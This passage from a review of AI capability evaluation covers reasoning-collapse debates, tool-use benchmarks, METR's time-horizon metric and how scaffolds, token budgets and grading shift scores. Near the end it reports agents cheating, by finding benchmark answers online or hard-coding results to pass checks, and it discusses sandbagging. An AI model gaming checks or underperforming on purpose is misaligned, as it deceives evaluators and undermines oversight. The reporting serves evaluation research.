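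Small errors can produce much of this pattern without any sudden loss of ability. Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, eight disks (255 moves) 8% of the time, and ten disks (1,023 moves) almost never. A chart of success rate against number of disks would therefore show a steep drop.

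Puzzle size also isn't a common scale. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) points out that the number of moves grows at a different rate in each puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n pieces of each colour need at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The next table shows the largest puzzles that models with constant, independent error rates would solve at least half the time:

| Accuracy per move | Longest solution at even odds | Tower of Hanoi | Checkers Jumping |
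|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 moves | 6 disks | 7 of each colour |
| 99.9% | 693 moves | 9 disks | 25 of each colour |
| 99.99% | 6,931 moves | 12 disks | 82 of each colour |

If these were three generations of one model, the curve for Tower of Hanoi would rise in a straight line and the curve for Checkers Jumping would bend steeply upwards, even though accuracy would have improved equally in both. Measuring the puzzles by number of moves instead of size removes this distortion.

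The number of moves a solution takes doesn't reliably show which of two different puzzles is harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that its training data contained fewer examples of River Crossing. They also found that Claude got through more than 100 moves of Hanoi with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point regardless of the number of disks, so accumulated slips don't fully explain the failures.

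### The dispute over what collapsed

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objects that the test failed to separate reasoning from the ability to write out long answers. A model had to list every move, and large puzzles need more moves than fit in an answer. Some of the River Crossing puzzles also had no solution, but the scoring still counted models as wrong for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, and such a boat can't get six or more pairs across.

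Both objections are correct, but they only rule out conclusions about the largest puzzles and don't explain the failures on smaller ones. If a move takes about ten tokens, an eight-disk solution needs around 2,500, far below the limit of 64,000. The limit would become a problem at about 13 disks, but Claude began to fail at eight. Claude also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable.

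Sinha and colleagues offer the more convincing account of those failures. The models followed a correct plan for many moves before making a mistake, and giving them the algorithm made no difference, as one would expect if the difficulty was in execution. Raju and Netrapalli also attribute the Hanoi results to accumulated error. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy fell rapidly beyond a threshold on most of its tasks, but concluded that reasoning had become unreliable rather than stopped. None of this explains why the models wrote less as they neared collapse. The *Comment* attributes this to the models having some awareness of their own limits, which is plausible but unproven.

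*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests whether more recent models still collapse, using a task that removes some of these problems. A hidden rule turns a string of zeros and ones into a single digit, and the model has to discover the rule one term at a time. At each depth, it receives the correct earlier terms and new examples, and has to find only the next term. The rules are random, so the model can't have memorised them, and it can't skip ahead because the earlier terms hide the effect of the next one.

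Even when the test supplied the correct history, accuracy on the next term collapsed as depth grew in both small and frontier models, though frontier models got further. The models' own earlier mistakes therefore can't be the cause. But each step also requires more calculation as depth grows. At a depth of 100, the model has to cancel the effects of about 50 earlier terms in a typical example before it can look for the next. The curve therefore reflects both the number of steps already completed and the amount of calculation in the current one.

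None of these collapse points establishes a ceiling on reasoning in general, because an AI system that loses track of a long, repetitive calculation can still do original mathematics. Koplow and colleagues themselves write that reported solutions to open problems, such as OpenAI's for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, suggest that reasoning models have some capacity to reason outside their training data.

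### What code changes

When Koplow and colleagues let models write and run programs, they no longer saw the collapse, even in small models. The information in the task and the next term to find were the same, but the model could describe the calculation once and leave the repetition to a computer, which doesn't lose accuracy after a thousand steps.

The same applies to Tower of Hanoi. A few lines of code can solve it, whether it has eight disks or 20. Without code, the puzzle mostly measures how long a model can go without making a mistake, whereas with code it measures whether the model can recognise the problem, write a correct program and check the output. The number of disks then hardly matters, so a code interpreter might raise a model's score from nearly zero to nearly perfect with no change in its parameters. Scores from a generation tested without code therefore don't belong on the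 same curve as scores from a generation tested with it.

A test without code is better for measuring how much reasoning a model can sustain by itself, while a test with code is closer to how people now use models for such work. Code doesn't fully remove the problem of long chains. Sinha and colleagues note that much reasoning is too loosely defined to turn into a program, and that a model has to be reliable just to call the right tools in the right order.

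## Tool use: from single calls to long tasks

Besides code interpreters, models can use tools such as search engines, databases, web browsers and booking systems, all through the same basic mechanism. The developer gives the model a written list of tools, with each tool's name, description and expected inputs. To use one, the model writes a short structured message containing the tool's name and the input values. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then makes another call or gives its answer.

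Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant to move a flight to Friday. The model has to choose the booking search rather than the refund tool, then write a valid call with the customer's surname and the date in the right fields. It has to chain calls, because it needs the flight number from the booking before it can look for seats on Friday. If the system rejects the date format, the model has to notice the error and correct it. A bigger job, such as rebooking 300 passengers after a cancellation, also needs a plan, and the model may hand some of the work to other agents and check their results.

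### Tests of the separate parts

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, launched in 2024, comes closest to testing only whether a model chooses the right tool and writes the call correctly. In its basic questions, the model sees a request and descriptions of one or more functions, and has to write the right call. A program compares the function name and each argument value with a list of acceptable answers, without running the call. Some questions offer only irrelevant functions, and the right response is to call none of them. Later versions added longer conversations, web search and memory, so overall scores from different years don't measure the same thing.

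τ-bench, which the company Sierra introduced in 2024, tests chains of calls within a conversation. A second language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the model under test has to help while following a written policy on matters like refunds. The grader then checks whether the database ended up in the right state. τ-bench also reports how often a model succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. At launch, GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks on all eight of eight attempts.

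Toolathlon (2025) tests longer chains of tool use. Its 108 tasks take about 20 turns on average and draw on 604 tools from 32 applications. Many of the tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The best model at launch, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. As with long chains of reasoning, small differences in reliability per step greatly affect whether a model completes a task of this length.

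Two other tests give the model a whole computer. Terminal-Bench provides a command line and a job, such as building a program from its source code, then checks the result. OSWorld provides a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, and sets 369 tasks in everyday applications. Both require some error repair, since commands fail and windows open in unexpected places. But neither measures repair separately, because a model that makes ten mistakes and fixes them all gets the same score as one that makes none. A better test of repair would insert the same fault into every model's run and record how many models recover. Skill at directing other agents is even harder to measure separately, because the result also depends on how good those agents are, so a fair comparison would have to give every model the same helpers.

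These tests go out of date quickly. When Sierra published a successor to τ-bench in June 2025, no model scored above 49% on its new telephone-support tasks. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97%. On OSWorld, the best model scored 12% in April 2024, compared with 72% for people. By September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61% on a revised version. A curve from GPT-3 to today's models on any one of these tests would probably stay at zero, rise steeply and then flatten near the maximum.

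### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon covers a much wider range by placing very short and very long tasks on one scale, the time they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, lasting from a minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps of a programmer's work that take one to 30 seconds, so that it could measure models from before 2023.

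| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script to convert data, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a program that tests trading strategies, to make it 30 times faster |

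METR used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, to measure how long the tasks take. Professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience attempted the longer tasks. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable successful times.

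Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, with the ability to run Python programs and shell commands. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. If a task had a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, the agent had to reach a threshold set at human level. Kwa and colleagues then fitted this formula to each agent's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

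Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The method resembles item response theory, except that a task's difficulty comes from human times rather than the models' own scores. This requires human time to be a good guide to difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that assumption doubtful for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

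The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80% it is

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, so it was dependable only on tasks much shorter than an hour. These horizons imply a β of about 1, which simplifies the formula to h/(h + t). The predicted chance of success is then 33% on a two-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour one.

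A model can reliably complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. METR also excludes jobs that are long only because they contain many separate parts. For example, it would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as separate one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once. This avoids the problem with the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, where a system could do the long additions in parallel.

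### The doubling time and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against release dates from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days). The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days. The researchers were more confident in this slope than in any single model's horizon. If the sample contained unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon would be higher, but the slope would change little.

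In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger collection of 228 tasks. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or an agent could exploit the scoring. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new estimates suggested faster progress:

| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
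|---|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| Old tasks, more models | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| New tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Old tasks, more models | since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| New tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from METR's change of tasks. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers them an improvement overall. The full trend since 2019, which uses the old estimates for the earliest models, still had a doubling time of 196 days.

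Trends fitted from a later start date show faster growth, whichever set of tasks is used. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning for reasoning sped up progress, but the recent estimates rest on few models and a short period. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending.

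### Running out of long tasks

Models soon reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and its task collection had no task longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The formula always produces a number, even for a model that succeeds on nearly every task, by extending the fitted curve to the task length at which the model should fail half the time. If few long tasks are available to show where that point is, results on short tasks have more influence on the estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that strictly better results can then lower a model's headline score, the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks shorter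 than 15 minutes. When METR changed all those failures to successes, the fitted curve became steeper and dropped to 50% sooner, which reduced the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

A handful of tasks can also change the result. About 15% of the collection is public, and removing those tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. Most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop came from the RE-Bench problems, on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate because the model is generally good at optimisation problems. Even if they are, an estimate shouldn't depend this much on so few tasks.

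The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the others. By its analysis, 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. METR is most likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which exaggerates the horizons of the best models. Its rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

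More long tasks would help, but each one is expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. That is more hours than METR used for all of its original timings. Many attempts would also fail, and METR uses only successful ones to set a task's length. By the time the new tasks are ready, models may be too capable for them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra doubts that her colleagues can build similar software tasks that will measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year. She cites agents that had already written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect.

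### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. They tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research and concluded that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. Their new task collection adds more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones.

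Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He estimates that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is about twice as fast as the original trend and amounts to about tenfold growth per year. It falls between the 89 and 131 days that METR estimated in January from different starting dates, so the update shows that fast growth continued but is poor evidence that it accelerated further. The update also does not support the forecast of a slowdown in 2026.

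Results were weaker on work that needs judgement, where nobody can check an answer quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's employees didn't consider any of these tests useful, but they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If both findings are accurate, the bar must be somewhat lower than producing a test that METR would want to use.

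The gap probably exists partly because reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. A program can score code or a maths answer within seconds, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good. The same difficulty affects measurement, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Plotting a curve for judgement may therefore require expert ratings, which are slower and less consistent than automatic checks.

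### Clean tasks and messy work

Many objections to METR's chart concern how well its tasks represent real work. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, they rarely penalize a single mistake, and little in the environment changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by counting up to 16 kinds of "messiness" in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, such as a limited resource or a need for real-time coordination. On HCAST, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after controlling for task length.

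Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the messier half of the tasks should provide the main result, since no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of them. Kwa and colleagues interpreted the same data differently. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between early 2023 and 2025. This suggests that messiness lowers success rates but doesn't slow their improvement. However, no task scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The study therefore doesn't show whether progress has been as fast on work of that kind.

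Later evidence from real workplaces is less favourable to METR. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's data on the outcomes of its employees' tasks. At 80% success, an extrapolation of METR's trend gave horizons 33 times longer than those OpenAI found internally. Naam reports that the gap has also been widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. The slower growth is a more serious criticism than the lower starting level, since a constant 33-fold gap would equal only about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the latest rate. However, the evidence for it covers only a few months, and Naam's comparison used horizons inferred from models' Epoch Capabilities Index scores instead of direct METR measurements.

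In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's ordinary work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two of the six have the highest scores on its capability index.

METR accepts much of this and warns against reading the horizon too broadly. It says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's working day, because most jobs involve other people and have no automatic scoring. In a follow-up study, METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is scored by a set of checks. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, but very different horizons.

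### Who sets the human times

Witkin's other main criticism concerns the people whose completion times METR used to measure task length. METR recruited them mostly through its employees' professional networks, collected about three successful attempts per task, and paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work. Only the fastest person on each task received a bonus for speed. They also lacked the background knowledge that an employee would have. When METR compared them with the maintainers of its own software, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. A task that METR would record as five hours could therefore take an experienced maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour.

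METR replies that its horizons refer to how long tasks take someone with little background, such as a new hire or a freelancer. This fits the maintainer experiment, where the agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. The reply fairly explains what the number means, but it makes "human time" a much narrower standard than the phrase suggests.

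An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor wouldn't change the doubling time. Witkin argues that the factor probably grows with task length, because experts save more time on long tasks. Suppose METR's times were twice too long for a one-hour task and eight times too long for a 16-hour task. The recorded rise from one hour to 16 would be four doublings, but the true rise, from half an hour to two hours, would be only two, so progress would be half as fast as it appeared. But in METR's recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead inflates short tasks most, and correcting for it would make progress look faster.

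ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis treating human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR may also have had stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but there was no data to test this.

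Witkin also suspects that models had seen many of the tasks in training, since almost two thirds of the HCAST task families he could identify were public in some form. METR's later comparison with private tasks weakens this objection for most models. But training can distort the result even without public solutions. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the objection that METR had only 14 tasks that were one to four hours long, the range where most of 2025's progress took place. Developers could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on security puzzles and machine-learning code, without improving its work in other fields.

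### A mixture of abilities

The time horizon is the longest-running curve for AI agents, but its early part doesn't measure tool use. The values for GPT-2 and GPT-3 come from tasks lasting a few seconds, which were short questions they answered without tools. GPT-2 couldn't run in METR's agent software, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a score of zero on all the longer tasks. The trend doesn't depend much on this early part. The doubling time was 191 days instead of 212 when calculated without the short tasks and using only models released since 2023.

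Among later models, tool skill matters but is only one of several things that decide whether a run succeeds. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by two of OpenAI's models and gave each one a main cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
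| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The clearest change is in repeating failed commands, which accounted for 39% of GPT-4's failures and 6% of o1's. Poor planning or choice of tools remained a minor cause for both. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the table doesn't show that o1 was more likely than GPT-4 to give up on the same task. But it does show that models can fail for quite different reasons, and we can't tell from a rise in the horizon which of these weaknesses has shrunk.

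None of the original tasks involved other agents, so the horizon from those tasks does not measure how well a model can direct other agents. Nearly all the tasks also let the agent work through a command line, which is a much narrower test than operating unfamiliar applications or dealing with a customer.

METR's time horizons also correlate strongly with general capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index accounts for 85% of the variation in them on a logarithmic scale, so at most 15% can be specific to long tasks, and the horizons' wide confidence intervals suggest the true figure is lower. METR's readings of failed runs could add some of the missing detail. If testers labelled failures the same way for each model generation, on the same tasks, they could plot error repair, tool choice and early abandonment separately, without new human timings.

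## Testing different models under comparable conditions

An agent's score depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs its loop of actions. It also depends on the token budget, the number of attempts and the scoring. These tend to change from one model generation to the next, so a rising curve may partly reflect changes in the test.

### Two rules for a fair comparison

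Evaluators can give every model the same prompt, scaffold and budget, as in the machine-learning test WeirdML, or find the best setup for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but assessing the limits of current AI requires leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

The choice can reverse a result. In this invented example, model B is the successor to model A:

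| | Common scaffold | Best scaffold for each |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (older) | 40% | 60% |
| Model B (newer) | 50% | 55% |

The newer model is ten points ahead under one rule and five points behind under the other, and both results could be correct. Testing with a common scaffold shows what happens if someone replaces A with B in an existing system and changes nothing else, while testing with the best scaffold for each model shows what it can do when someone builds a system around it. For dangerous abilities, the best-scaffold result usually matters more, because a determined attacker would build such a system.

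Using the same scaffold for every model may favour one developer's models. If testers instead use the best setup they can find for each model, the results depend on how hard they searched. If they spend two weeks on the new model and two days on the old one, the curve will partly reflect that difference in effort. Epoch AI also warns that customising a scaffold for each model risks fitting the scaffold to the test.

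Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure the value of such effort in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and estimated how much extra training compute would have raised scores by the same amount. Most techniques matched the gain from increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some matched the gain from a more than twentyfold increase. Those figures describe the models of the time, so recent measurements are a better guide to current ones.

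### How much the scaffold matters

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a similar example from a related test, SWE-bench Pro, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Papers often present smaller differences, of two to four points, as meaningful advances.

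Scaffolds can also affect which model performs best. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that on Online Mind2Web, a test of whether agents can use websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well agents follow banking rules. One Qwen model was the most compliant of those tested when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%), and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The models' confidence intervals overlap, so the exact ranks are unreliable.

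Testers can't assume that a company's own scaffold will get the best results from its model. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two benchmarks but not on Terminal-Bench, and OpenAI's Codex never gave GPT its highest score.

Some comparisons found that the scaffold had hardly any effect. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two products with METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them before the agent takes one. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

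One likely reason is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although there was no user. METR had been testing models inside these products since April 2025, although *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises it for not doing so. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also found stable results on AI research tasks, where three models ranked in the same order under all three scaffold settings.

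The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on the test. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated it for nine benchmarks, using nearly 30,000 agent runs from HAL. They measured how reliably each benchmark ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves.

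Adding tasks can't fully close this gap. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking would be

maximum reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA²/n)

Here σ_M² is the variation between models that persists across scaffolds, σ_MA² is the variation that arises because some models work better with some scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two kinds of variation are equal, the maximum reliability is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. On Online Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but they suggest that adding a few scaffolds would often be a better use of money than adding hundreds of tasks.

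### Token budgets and repeated attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *More compute, more capability* that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones only newer models can do.

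On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about two hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. The exact figures are uncertain because the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the collection, which AISI notes elsewhere takes 12 hours. Still, two organisations could test the same models on the same tasks with different token budgets and report quite different rates of progress.

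McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models in one scaffold with budgets above the usual ones:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
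| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro are small mainly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two tests by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger hardly helped. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

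Even for software, a larger token budget doesn't always make much difference. When METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million tokens, the time horizon barely changed. A higher reasoning setting doesn't reliably help either. It gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues.

The number of attempts can distort a trend as well. McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On all five tests, newer models tended to gain less from this than older ones. Counting the best of many attempts can therefore make progress look slower, just as a tight token limit can.

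Scores also depend on whether models get feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the tester told models whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when the tester did not. Such feedback is realistic for code that comes with tests, but not for most open-ended questions.

Testers also have to decide whether equal budgets mean equal tokens or equal money. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and tokens on three of eight benchmarks, but between accuracy and cost on only one. Prices are a poor basis for a long-running curve because they can change after a model's release, as when OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%. Prices are more useful for judging who could afford to use an ability.

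### Cheating, leaked answers and faulty scoring

Agents with more tools have more ways to cheat. In HAL's logs, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases where an agent working on AssistantBench, a test of web research, came across the benchmark's answers online. On two other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the checks. One scaffold included real test questions among its worked examples, so the team discarded that scaffold's results. Leaked questions are a particular problem for curves across generations, because the longer a test has been public, the more likely it is that a new model was trained on it.

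The scaffold may affect how often models cheat, but the evidence is weak. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tests two models on both their developers' scaffolds and a shared one. On the shared scaffold, GPT-5.4's cheating rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%, but neither change was statistically significant. With rates this high, a curve of raw scores on these tasks would be a poor measure of ability under either scaffold.

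The grading software can be wrong too. HAL had reported that a general-purpose scaffold did worse than specialised ones. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced the 13-point gap on τ-bench's airline tasks to a grading error. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in a certain way, so it scored about half of the general scaffold's runs and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs, the gap closed. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error. The airline tasks are also one of the nine tests Hardy and colleagues used, so the error may have inflated their estimate of the scaffold effect there. It doesn't affect their result for Online Mind2Web.

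Re-scoring old runs with a new grader can also change the results. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Liu found that an announced correction moved Google's Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another case, the re-scoring software misidentified how four sets of runs had been recorded and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error.

Some differences in scores come from outside the scaffold and the grader. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that a τ-bench score was 23 points higher with MiniMax's own interface than with the standard one. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with another version under the same name without notice.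 Repeating a test therefore requires a record of more than the model's name and scaffold.

### METR's procedure

METR combines the two rules. It chooses a scaffold using practice tasks that are separate from the main test, which limits the risk of fitting the scaffold to the test questions.

Testers also need to know which failures they may fix. METR (2024) divided failures into three groups. "Spurious" failures are easy to fix and don't reflect a limit on the model's ability, so METR corrects them even if they appear during the main test. In the comparison with Claude Code and Codex, for example, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. "Real" failures have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that would help on the current task but might cause problems on others.

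In the main test, the agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Software then flags possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. METR also checks whether the token limit held the model back. One method is to recalculate the time horizon for lower limits, counting every run unfinished at that point as a failure. A sudden rise in the time horizon near the real limit suggests that the agent was rushing to submit its work. This process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

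In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR used those pairings for its main estimates. It gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million. These choices are a sensible compromise between finding each model's best performance and keeping conditions similar, but the gap between the two models' time horizons may partly reflect the different setups.

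### Low ability or low effort

A model can get a low score because the tester failed to bring out its ability, or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Better tools and larger budgets can solve the first problem but may not help with the second, since a model can sandbag with any scaffold. So if no setup improves a score, that is some evidence that the model lacks the ability, but not proof.

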